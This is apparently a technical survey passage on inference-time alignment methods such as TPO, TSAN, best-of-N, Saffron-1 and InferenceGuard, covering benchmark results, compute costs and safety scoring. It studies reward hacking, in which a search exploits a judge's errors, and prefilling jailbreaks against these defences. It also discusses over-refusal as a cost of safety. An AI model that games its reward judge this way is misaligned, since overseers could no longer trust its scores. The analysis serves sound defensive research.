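Li and colleagues also compared TPO fairly directly with training. They used the same FsfairX reward model to build preference pairs, then trained Llama-3.1-70B-SFT on them with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The trained model scored 50.4 on Arena-Hard and 63.4 on MATH-500, well below the 69.7 and 71.2 that the untrained model reached with TPO. On AlpacaEval with the length correction, they were almost level, with 32.3 for the trained model and 33.0 for TPO. Here too, the trained model answered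 once per prompt, while TPO chose from 15 answers.

With $N = 20$ and $D = 5$, TPO samples 120 answers per request, eight times as many as at the standard setting. This raised Llama-3.1-70B-SFT's Arena-Hard score from 69.7 to 77.5, but the model solved only three more problems on MATH-500.

One result suggests that TPO does more than fit the quirks of a single reward model. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3.1-70B-SFT's average score from the reward model FsfairX was −4.1 without TPO and −0.6 when TPO optimised for FsfairX's scores. When TPO optimised for a different reward model's scores, the average FsfairX score was even higher, at 0.1. The two reward models may still share biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

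TPO also made answers more consistent. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and measured how much the answers' reward scores varied. TPO reduced the spread for every model they tested, and Llama-3.1-70B-SFT with TPO varied less than the preference-trained models did without it. They suggest that a more consistent model is less likely to unexpectedly produce something harmful. That is plausible for accidental harm, though a narrow spread of scores would not reveal a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly.

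### Is it better than sampling more answers?

With no rounds of revision, TPO is best-of-N. The critiques are worthwhile only if they improve answers more than using the same compute to draw more samples would. Li and colleagues compared TPO at its standard setting with best-of-30 and best-of-60, using GPT-4 to choose the better answer. Their conference poster breaks the results down by dataset.

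| TPO (15 answers) against | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | HH-RLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 61.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| Best-of-60 | 59.3% | 53.5% | 59.7% | 57.5% |

TPO beat best-of-60 with a quarter as many answers, but the margin was modest. The comparison used at most 100 prompts from each dataset, so the 53.5% on Arena-Hard could easily be chance. It also didn't correct for any preference the judge had for longer answers. Best-of-60 can generate all its answers at once, so with enough hardware users would wait for one generation instead of TPO's seven.

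Critiques should help because best-of-N can only select from what the model has already written, whereas a written suggestion to cover a missing point makes that point likely in every draft of the next batch. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that under mild conditions a properly tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate, but their analysis concerns answers drawn from a fixed reference model. TPO changes the model's input, and therefore the distribution its answers are drawn from, so it can beat best-of-N without contradicting the theorem.

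Mathematics is a cleaner test because an answer's length can't affect its score. *∇-Reasoner* used TPO as a baseline on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with two answers per batch and two rounds. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is much harder.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.2% | 43.0% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| TPO ($N = 2$, $D = 2$) | 77.6% | 55.9% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
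| Best-of-8 | 77.8% | 55.9% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| *∇-Reasoner* | 80.4% | 56.8% | 26.6% | 20.0% |

On the easier sets, TPO matched best-of-8 with six answers and four critiques or instructions, so the total number of calls was about the same or slightly higher. On AIME it did much worse. A model that can seldom solve a problem can seldom say what is wrong with its solution either, and then a fresh attempt is more useful than advice. TPO was also at a disadvantage because it was run with a width of two, whereas Li and colleagues used five. With only two answers, the first batch will usually contain no correct solution to a hard problem. The AIME sets have only about 30 problems each, so all these percentages are rough.

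### Where the policy model is too weak

TPO is demanding because the policy model has to explain a ranking, turn the explanation into advice and then follow that advice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not do this well enough, and the average reward of its answers on HH-RLHF fell over successive rounds. Li and colleagues conclude that TPO needs a certain level of skill at following instructions, and suggest that extra training on the critique steps might help small models.

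The cache still holds the first batch, so the answer the system returns scores at least as well as the best of those drafts. The falling average therefore does not mean that users would get worse and worse answers. In effect, TPO on this model becomes a slow version of best-of-5 that uses more compute.

*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) proposes a rival method and compares it with TPO, running TPO for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Outperforming TPO on that model is weak evidence that a method would also outperform it on a larger one.

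### What it costs

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO needs 9.3 PFLOPs per request on a 70-billion-parameter model, a PFLOP being a million billion arithmetic operations. They put the cost of DPO training for the same model at 72,840 PFLOPs, for 64,000 training examples. In the paper they describe the cost of one request as less than 0.01% of the cost of training. The division gives a little more:

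$$\frac{9.3}{72{,}840} \approx 0.013\%$$

The Li and colleagues poster has the corrected figure. The difference is small, but the comparison itself is misleading for a busy service, because training happens once and TPO runs on every request. The totals meet after

$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ requests}$$

Running TPO on a million requests would use as much computation as about 128 rounds of DPO training, so TPO would match one round after about 7,800 requests. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the training figure appears to leave out the five answers per prompt sampled to build the training pairs. Any popular product would still reach that number within a day.

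For an operator who already has a trained model, it is more useful to compare TPO with an ordinary answer. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 0.57 PFLOPs for a pass over 4,096 tokens, the maximum length in the estimate. TPO's 9.3 PFLOPs equal about 16 such passes, which is in line with its 19 calls to the policy model. TPO therefore takes roughly 15 to 20 times as much computation as answering once.

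TPO makes more sense when there are few requests, when preferences change too often for retraining, or when only some requests need it. The published version has no gate to select requests, so it runs on every one. In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, the judge flagged 2,093. Running TPO on only those would take about 19,500 PFLOPs, compared with 930,000 for all 100,000.

### Combining several candidates

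TPO ignores most of what it samples. In the robotics example, answers $v_2$ and $v_4$ play no further part, even if one of them contained a useful fact that $v_3$ lacked. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, try to use more of the batch. The method, TSAN for short, takes its name from self-attention, the operation by which a language model weighs the tokens it has read when it computes the next one. In that operation, a "query" is compared with "keys" to decide how much of each "value" to use. TSAN imitates this in prose:

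1. The policy model writes several answers, and a reward model scores them. The system joins the top $k$ into one numbered text, which serves as both keys and values. The user's prompt is the query.
2. A language model reads the prompt and the numbered answers, and writes an analysis of what each one does well and badly. This analysis takes the place of numerical attention weights.
3. A language model reads the analysis and the answers, and merges their strengths into a new answer.
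4. As in TPO, a language model criticises the merged answer, turns the criticism into instructions and writes $M$ revisions.
5. The reward model scores the new answers, the system selects a new top $k$, and the loop repeats. At the end the system returns the highest-scoring answer from any round.

The critique in step 4 also includes suggestions for improving the prompts used in steps 2 and 3. Like TPO's gradient, the attention is an analogy and involves no numerical weighting. Merging is attractive when drafts are good in different ways, for instance if one is accurate and another is clear. But it could also carry an error from one draft into an answer that otherwise wouldn't have contained it.

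Mo and colleagues used $k = 4$ and $M = 4$, and ran TPO with four candidates for comparison. They compressed the Llama models to about 4 bits per weight to reduce memory use. The table includes gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, plain | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT alone | 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
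| With TPO, 3 rounds | 20.2 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| With TSAN, 3 rounds | 17.1 | 18.6 | 8.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct alone | 18.2 | 21.7 | 6.8 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B alone | 70.3 | 61.6 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
| With TPO, 5 rounds | 72.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 95.0 |
| With TSAN, 5 rounds | 75.9 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 97.6 |

On gpt-oss-20B, TSAN beat TPO on every measure in the table. On Llama-3.1-70B-SFT their scores were closer, and TPO solved 19 more mathematics problems than TSAN. The abstract's claim that TSAN lifts this model above Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct holds for Arena-Hard 2 and mathematics but not for either AlpacaEval measure.

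With these settings, TSAN also produces five new answers per round, compared with TPO's four, and its users wait for five generations in sequence instead of three. Mo and colleagues estimate that it uses 11.78 PFLOPs per request, about 27% more than the published figure for TPO. They found that increasing either $k$ or $M$ raised the reward score further, but both changes use more computation, so this does not show that merging uses computation better than extra samples or rounds of TPO.

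Mo and colleagues also ran TSAN on Qwen-3-Plus, which outsiders can use only through a paid service. After three rounds, its Arena-Hard 2 score rose from 47.3 to 72.1. On AlpacaEval 2, the plain win rate rose slightly, from 68.4 to 69.9, but the length-corrected rate fell from 65.1 to 57.6. The answers had evidently grown longer without becoming proportionally better.

TPO's average reward fell on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but TSAN's reward score rose over the first rounds. Mo and colleagues suggest that a small model finds it easier to compare concrete answers than to act on an abstract critique. But the two curves are comparable only if both show the average score of the new answers, because the best score in a cache can never fall.

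### Independent tests of TPO

The *∇-Reasoner* and TSAN experiments are also the closest to replications of TPO, since neither team includes its inventors. In both, TPO improved on a single answer from the older models. On Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, Mo and colleagues measured a 10-point gain on MATH-500, close to the 9.4 points that Li and colleagues reported. But the same model scored 22.0 without TPO in one study and 61.8 in the other. Compression to 4 bits is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap, so the tests probably differed in some other way, such as how they extracted the final answer.

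The gains shrank on the stronger model. With gpt-oss-20B, TPO added 2.7 points on Arena-Hard 2 but solved five fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500, where there was little room to improve. TPO's average reward on HH-RLHF also fell, from 1.63 to 1.44. This is odd, because a method that returns the highest-scoring of many answers should not average lower than a single draft. The same thing happened to TSAN on Qwen-3-Plus. Some detail of the implementation or the scoring may have differed from the published algorithm.

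Both teams were also testing TPO as a rival to their own method, so they had little reason to find its best settings. Neither used a policy model released in 2026. Models that already reason at length before answering may criticise and correct their drafts without being asked, which would leave less for TPO to improve. The small gains on gpt-oss-20B, which reasons at length before answering, fit that explanation.

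## What happens when the score being optimised measures harm?

TPO could serve as an output defence if the score it optimised measured harm. Li and colleagues used two safety benchmarks, BeaverTails (700 prompts) and XSTest (450 prompts). On XSTest, a model should refuse the unsafe prompts and answer the ones that only sound unsafe, and the guard model WildGuard classifies each response as a refusal or an answer.

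### TPO's safety results

| Policy model | Setting | BeaverTails, average reward | XSTest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | No TPO | −6.4 | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | $N = 5$, $D = 2$ | −3.6 | 89.6% |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct | No TPO | −5.2 | 87.1% |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct | $N = 5$, $D = 2$ | −3.4 | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | $N = 5$, $D = 2$ | −4.8 | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | $N = 20$, $D = 5$ | −4.1 | 89.6% |

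The BeaverTails scores rose a lot, but this is weak evidence that the answers became safer. The benchmark has no official metric, so Li and colleagues reported the average score from FsfairX, the same reward model that guided TPO. Since TPO returns the highest-scoring of 15 answers, this average would almost certainly have risen even if the answers had become no safer. FsfairX also measures general preference rather than harm. It might well score a refusal that explains itself above a curt one, although neither is harmful.

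One result is less circular because TPO optimised a different reward model's scores from the FsfairX scores used to evaluate the answers. With TPO, Llama-3.1-70B-SFT averaged −4.1 on BeaverTails, compared with −6.7 after DPO training based on FsfairX. The answers therefore improved on a measure that TPO was not directly optimising, but FsfairX still measures general preference.

XSTest is more informative because WildGuard was not used in the search. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the gain of 0.9 points is four prompts out of 450, which could easily be chance. Mistral's gain of about 16 prompts is more encouraging. However, accuracy combines two opposite errors, so a model that wrongly answered ten more unsafe prompts and stopped refusing ten safe ones would get the same score.

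The larger setting, with 120 answers per request, generated eight times as many answers as the smaller one and raised the BeaverTails reward from −4.8 to −4.1. Accuracy on XSTest, the independent test, fell from 90.4% to 89.6%. That is again a difference of only four prompts, too few to show that the extra search made the model less safe.

Mo and colleagues later ran TPO on the same two benchmarks with the same reward model. On their compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, the BeaverTails reward rose from −10.07 to −6.67 after three rounds and −6.53 after five. XSTest accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.6% after three rounds and was the same after five. On gpt-oss-20B, TPO raised XSTest accuracy from 84.5% to 86.0%. XSTest accuracy did rise with extra rounds of TSAN on the larger gpt-oss-120B, from 85.0% after three to 88.9% after five.

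Neither team used jailbreaks, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of TPO against them. Two papers from 2026 test related methods against attacks, but neither includes TPO in its comparisons. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* compares its method with best-of-N and other reward-guided methods under an attack that supplies the opening of the model's answer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* optimises a safety score directly and tests the result on jailbreak prompts.

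TPO's algorithm suggests how a jailbreak could affect its revisions. If one of the first five drafts is a refusal and the reward model ranks it highest, the policy model will explain why refusing was better, and the next batch will probably contain more refusals. If all five drafts comply, as they often would under a strong jailbreak, TPO contrasts a higher-scoring harmful answer with a lower-scoring one. Its usual advice to add detail and examples could then make the answer more dangerous.

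### Three objectives

The direction of the search depends on what the score rewards. Suppose one judge rates an answer's helpfulness $h(y)$ and another rates its harm $c(y)$, both from 0 to 1. An operator could combine the two ratings in at least three ways:

$$\text{Harm alone:} \quad \min_y \; c(y)$$

$$\text{Weighted score:} \quad \max_y \; h(y) - \lambda\, c(y)$$

$$\text{Harm limit:} \quad \max_y \; h(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(y) \le \kappa$$

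The weight $\lambda$ is how much helpfulness the operator would give up to avoid one unit of harm, and $\kappa$ is the most harm the operator will accept.

The next table applies them to the question about how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. The ratings are invented for illustration, and the last three columns give the weighted score for different values of $\lambda$.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
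|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed: the doses that cause poisoning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Careful: the packet's limit, and when to call a poison centre | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimising harm alone selects the refusal. It would do so even if the alternative had a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of 0.001, because helpfulness doesn't affect the score.

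The careful answer scores higher than the detailed one when $0.7 - 0.1\lambda > 0.9 - 0.3\lambda$, that is, $\lambda > 1$, and higher than the refusal when $0.7 - 0.1\lambda > 0$, that is, $\lambda < 7$. It therefore scores highest for any weight between 1 and 7. A harm limit of 0.1 also selects the careful answer, because the limit rules out the detailed answer and the careful answer is more helpful than the refusal.

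Harm judges usually rate what a text contains, and a refusal contains nothing dangerous. A refusal can still do harm, because a person who has swallowed too many tablets may be worse off if nobody tells them to call a poison centre. If the judge rated the refusal at 0.2 for this reason, minimising harm would select the careful answer.

*ASGuard* (2025) reports a real case of safety gained through refusal, although the defences it tests change the model instead of its output. On Llama 3.1 8B, a defence called Circuit Breaker reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but its R-Score, a measure of robustness that over-refusal lowers, fell to 30.6. The paper's own method reduced the attack success rate by 34 percentage points and kept an R-Score of 71.8.

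The weighted score and the harm limit can also lead to different choices, because extra helpfulness can offset extra harm in the weighted score. If a fourth answer had a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of 0.15, its weighted score at $\lambda = 3$ would be 0.55, so it would rank above the careful answer despite exceeding the harm limit of 0.1.

A limit can also select answers that no weight would. Consider a vaguer answer with a helpfulness of 0.4 and a harm of 0.08. It wins under a limit of 0.08. Under the weighted score, it beats the careful answer only if $\lambda > 15$ and beats the refusal only if $\lambda < 5$, so it never comes first. The drawback of a limit is that it treats a harm of 0.11 like a harm of 0.9, so near the boundary, small errors by the judge can change which answers are allowed.

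A limit may also rule out every draft. The operator can handle this by adding a fixed refusal to the candidates, which also helps when a jailbreak has made every draft harmful. Some methods enforce a limit while the model is still writing.

Both the weighted score and the limit need separate ratings for helpfulness and harm. An ordinary reward model combines the two at whatever rate its annotators applied, and the operator can't adjust that rate. Its scores also have no fixed zero on which to base a limit. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) built PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Its labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The severity labels could help an operator give serious harms more weight.

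### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

So far the example has assumed that the ratings are correct. In practice they contain errors, and a search through many drafts makes those errors more likely to reach the user. If a policy model writes 15 harmful drafts, and each has a 5% chance of passing the judge, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

With a single draft, the chance would be 5%. With 120 drafts, as in TPO's larger setting, it would be 99.8%. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, but a longer search gives it more opportunities to make a mistake.

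The 54% figure assumes that the judge's errors on the drafts are independent, which they probably aren't, because drafts for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the judge always passed or rejected all 15 together, the chance of a harmful draft passing would still be 5%, so a realistic figure is probably between 5% and 54%. The calculation also assumes that every draft is harmful. If some were safe and scored higher, the system would return one of those instead.

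TPO might also make harmful answers more likely to pass the judge with each round. If a harmful draft with warnings scores higher than one without, the critique is likely to attribute the higher score to the warnings, and the next batch will then contain more of them. Nobody has shown that TPO produces such answers, but its selection step would favour them if added harmless text made the judge miss the harm, as it did with WildGuard.

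A second judge that takes no part in the search can reduce the risk. If it checks only the final answer, misses 5% of harmful ones and makes errors independently of the first judge, the chance of a harmful answer getting through falls from 54% to about 2.7%. The system should block an answer that fails this check rather than search again until one passes, because searching again would make the second judge part of the search and recreate the problem. If the two judges share errors, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, the chance will be higher than 2.7%.

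### Over-optimisation

The same problem affects judges of general quality. *Over-optimisation*, also called reward hacking, means continuing to raise a judge's score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard way to study it. One reward model, called "gold", represents true quality, and another, called the "proxy", serves as the imperfect judge. The researchers optimise the proxy score and measure how the gold score changes.

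*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring draft is often one whose score is too high.

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how quality can rise and then fall. Suppose 99% of drafts are ordinary. Their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge ranks them correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless, but the judge scores them above all the others. The best of $N$ ordinary drafts has an average quality of $N/(N+1)$, and the chance that a batch contains no worthless draft is $0.99^N$. The average quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is therefore

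$$\frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.99^N$$

| Drafts | Chance that a worthless draft wins | Average quality of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 15 | 14% | 0.81 |
| 60 | 45% | 0.54 |
| 120 | 70% | 0.30 |

The judge's score keeps rising. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the drafts is worthless in this way, quality peaks at about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ drafts. If the judge made this error on 0.1% of drafts instead of 1%, the peak would move only from 10 drafts to about 31.

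Khalaf and colleagues prove a more general result for best-of-N and some related methods. Under certain mathematical conditions, true quality can change direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not show that every system will eventually get worse, because it allows a steady rise. The result is useful in practice because the peak of a curve with at most one turning point is fairly easy to find.

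### How far the search moves from the original model

Researchers usually measure the strength of optimisation by how far the returned answers have moved from what the policy model would normally write. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi'(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the original model and $\pi'$ is the whole system, including the search. The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability under both.

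For best-of-N, there is a simple bound. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible drafts, weighted by probability, that score lower than a particular answer. That answer wins if all the other $n - 1$ drafts score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ drafts could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the answer's original probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

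$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.81 for 5 drafts, 1.77 for 15 and 3.80 for 120. The eightfold increase from 15 to 120 drafts only about doubles the divergence.

The derivation assumes that no two drafts tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, can overstate the divergence by any amount. If a model can write only two answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability $1/2^n$. The true divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound.

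The factor $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so best-of-n can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draft. If the model writes a particular deceptive answer once in 10,000 drafts, best-of-15 will return it at most 15 times in 10,000. TPO has no such cap, because its critiques change what the policy model reads. Its later drafts could include unusual answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

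Written feedback gives the policy model more information than a single numerical reward, and Mo and colleagues describe it as a way to overcome the limits of such a reward, including reward hacking. But TPO and TSAN still use a single number to choose which answers to compare and which one to return, so both methods can still favour a draft that exploits the judge's errors.

Using a more capable policy model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. In the 2022 experiments, larger policy models wrote better answers overall and gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to over-optimise. The right amount of divergence therefore depends on the method, and a value that is safe for best-of-n may not be safe for TPO.

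More training data for the reward model does help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further search brings no benefit. Doubling $\log M$ means squaring $M$, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. The law fitted the experiments closely, but it holds only up to constant factors, so an operator can't use it to read off the best number of drafts.

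### Ways to limit over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to search less. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting at which true quality peaks. It needs both proxy and true scores for a sample of answers, so an operator who has only one unreliable judge can't use it. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of drafts at random for each request. In theory, this comes very close to the best possible trade-off between the proxy score and KL divergence. It has only one parameter, but an operator still has to tune it to avoid over-optimisation.

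*Soft best-of-n* keeps the number of drafts fixed but doesn't always return the one with the highest score. It picks draft $i$ with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is the draft's score. A very large $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and $\beta = 0$ picks at random. The four drafts about robotics courses in the TPO example scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. With $\beta = 1$, soft best-of-n would return the top-scoring draft 95% of the time. With $\beta = 0.3$, it would do so 57% of the time, and would return the lowest-scoring draft 9% of the time.

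*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, using 75 candidates per choice and two kinds of error in how strongly the robot responds to commands (its dynamics).

| Dynamics error | Selection | Tasks completed safely | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive | Highest score | 48.7% | 7.8% |
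| Under-responsive | Soft, $\beta = 16$ | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive | Highest score | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Over-responsive | Soft, $\beta = 8$ | 52.2% | 7.2% |

The paper reports a modest benefit and no single $\beta$ that was best for both measures under every type of error. An operator would therefore need to know roughly what kinds of error the judge makes before choosing $\beta$.

A different approach is to distrust high scores on unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that reward hacking happens when a reward model scores answers unlike those it learned from. Its method, "caution", applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of assuming that an uncertain estimate is too high. As the number of drafts grew, ordinary best-of-N got better and then worse, while the version with caution kept improving. The paper criticises an earlier method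 of this kind for rejecting better answers that were only slightly unusual.

These remedies need some care when the score measures harm. Soft best-of-n sometimes returns a draft with a poor score by design, which is acceptable if the draft is a little less helpful, but not if the judge rated it as dangerous. It would be sensible to remove every draft above the harm limit first, then use soft selection on helpfulness among the rest.

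The best number of drafts also depends on who writes the prompts. In the simple model above, ten drafts were best when 1% of them fooled the judge. If an attacker found a prompt that raised this share to 20%, the best number would be two, and an operator still using 15 drafts would return answers with an average quality of 0.03.

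## Which other methods search for a safe answer while generating it?

Revision methods, including TPO, start with a complete draft and try to improve it. A judge can also guide the policy model earlier by scoring an unfinished answer, so that the system drops a dangerous continuation before the model finishes it.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Best-of-N, the simplest search for a safe answer, finishes every draft before the judge scores any of them. This wastes compute on drafts that go wrong early. Eight drafts of 200 tokens take 1,600 tokens. If a judge could pick the two most promising drafts after 25 tokens and the model finished only those, it would need only $8 \times 25 + 2 \times 175 = 550$ tokens.

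Scoring partial answers can also find safe answers that best-of-N would probably miss. Suppose an answer has five sentences, and a jailbroken model has a 50% chance of writing each one safely. Only one draft in 32 is then safe throughout, so best-of-8 finds a safe draft 22% of the time. A system that samples eight versions of each sentence, and keeps a safe one before moving on, succeeds far more often:

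$$(1 - 0.5^8)^5 \approx 0.98$$

Both systems generate 40 sentences. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent and the judge never makes a mistake, which is much less realistic for a partial answer than a complete one.

Partial answers are harder to judge because harmless and harmful answers can start with the same words. "To kill" might continue with "a process in Linux". To choose between partial answers, the system needs to know how harmful the finished answer is likely to be:

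$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s)}\big[c(y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $y$ is a complete answer that begins with $s$, and $c(y)$ is the harm in $y$. The value depends on what this policy model tends to write next. A judge trained on complete answers instead measures the harm in $s$ as it stands. It may pass "Sure, here are the steps", which contains nothing harmful yet, and flag an answer that repeats a dangerous request in order to refuse it.

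Revision can repair any part of a draft, but a step-by-step search can't change text that all its remaining branches share. If every branch begins with an agreement to list the steps of a crime, the search can only choose how the list continues. Searching can also delay the answer, because a service can safely show the user only the words that all open branches share.

### Saffron-1: one judge call for every possible next token

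Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *SAFFRON-1* whether search methods that help with reasoning also help against jailbreaks. They used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:". The policy model, Llama 3 8B, wrote at most 32 tokens after the ten that the attack supplied. The guard model Llama Guard 3 1B was the judge.

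The more elaborate searches did worse than best-of-N with the same amount of computation. At about 90 trillion arithmetic operations (TFLOPs), roughly 50% of attacks succeeded against best-of-N. About 70% succeeded against beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial answers at each step, and about 80% against Monte Carlo tree search, which explores how partial answers might continue.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the computation needed to call the judge. To compare $K$ possible next tokens, beam search adds each one to the text and calls the judge $K$ times. With four branches, ten candidates per branch and 32 tokens, that makes 1,280 calls, compared with four for best-of-4. Even a judge with an eighth of the policy model's parameters can then use more computation than the policy model.

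They also conclude that exploring more continuations makes the search less efficient, but this partly depends on how they measured efficiency. Doubling the continuations per branch from two to four reduced attack success from 78% to 56% and increased the computation from 122 to 320 TFLOPs. Their efficiency score is

$$\frac{\log(L / \text{computation})}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on computation that they set to 500 TFLOPs for beam search. With a limit above about 3,800, the wider search would have scored better. The comparison with best-of-N doesn't have this problem, although the reported rates suggest that it used only 32 prompts.

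Saffron-1 replaces the judge with a *multifurcation reward model*, which returns a score for every token in the vocabulary at once. If $R(sa)$ is the ordinary judge's score for the text $s$ followed by the token $a$, the new model $M_\theta$ learns to approximate all these scores in one call:

$$M_\theta(s)_a \approx R(sa) \quad \text{for every token } a$$

To train it, the researchers ran Llama Guard 3 1B on successive partial versions of conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset, which gave about four million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of the guard model to minimise

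$$\big(M_\theta(s_{<j})_{s_j} - R(s_{\le j})\big)^2$$

where $s_{<j}$ is the text before token $s_j$, and $s_{\le j}$ includes that token. Each example therefore corrects only one entry in the list, the score for the token that actually came next. Most predictions were within one point of the original judge's score, on a scale from about −10 to 10.

At each step, Saffron-1 considers the likely next tokens for each of its $N$ branches and keeps the $N$ extensions with the highest predicted scores. Some tokens never appear in the training text, so their scores are arbitrary, and a search for high scores could easily select them. Saffron-1 therefore sets their scores to minus infinity. This prevents one form of over-optimisation, but unusual combinations of familiar tokens can still receive misleading scores. Because many of the excluded tokens come from languages other than English, excluding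 them could also make it harder to answer in those languages.

Branches that begin with the same tokens also share the cached computations for those tokens. If four 32-token branches share their first 20 tokens, the system stores results for $20 + 4 \times 12 = 68$ tokens instead of 128.

The table gives the attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts. All the defences had the same computing budget.

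| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 is clearly the best of these, but even with 64 branches, 33.6% of attacks still succeeded on HEx-PHI. The system always returns one of its branches, so it has no safe option when all of them are harmful. The 32-token limit also means the test can't detect harm that would have appeared later in the answer.

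The only evidence about Saffron-1's helpfulness is a few examples. In one, a user asked which drug to use for suicide, and the model using Saffron-1 refused and encouraged the user to contact a crisis line or a health professional. That is better than a bare refusal, but the experiments included no ordinary requests.

### InferenceGuard: a harm budget for each answer

Saffron-1's score measures only safety, whereas InferenceGuard looks for the most helpful answer within a harm limit. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Aligner's) treats writing as a *constrained Markov decision process*. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token. A cost model can assign a safety cost to every token, while the task cost, which is lower for more helpful answers, is assigned at the end.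 The aim is to minimise the task cost while keeping the total safety cost within a budget $d$.

In the standard version, the budget applies only to the average answer. With a budget of 10, a system could give half its users answers that cost 0 and the other half answers that cost 20. InferenceGuard instead applies the budget to every answer. It adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state and updates it after each token:

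$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_{\text{safety}}(s_t, y_t)}{\gamma}$$

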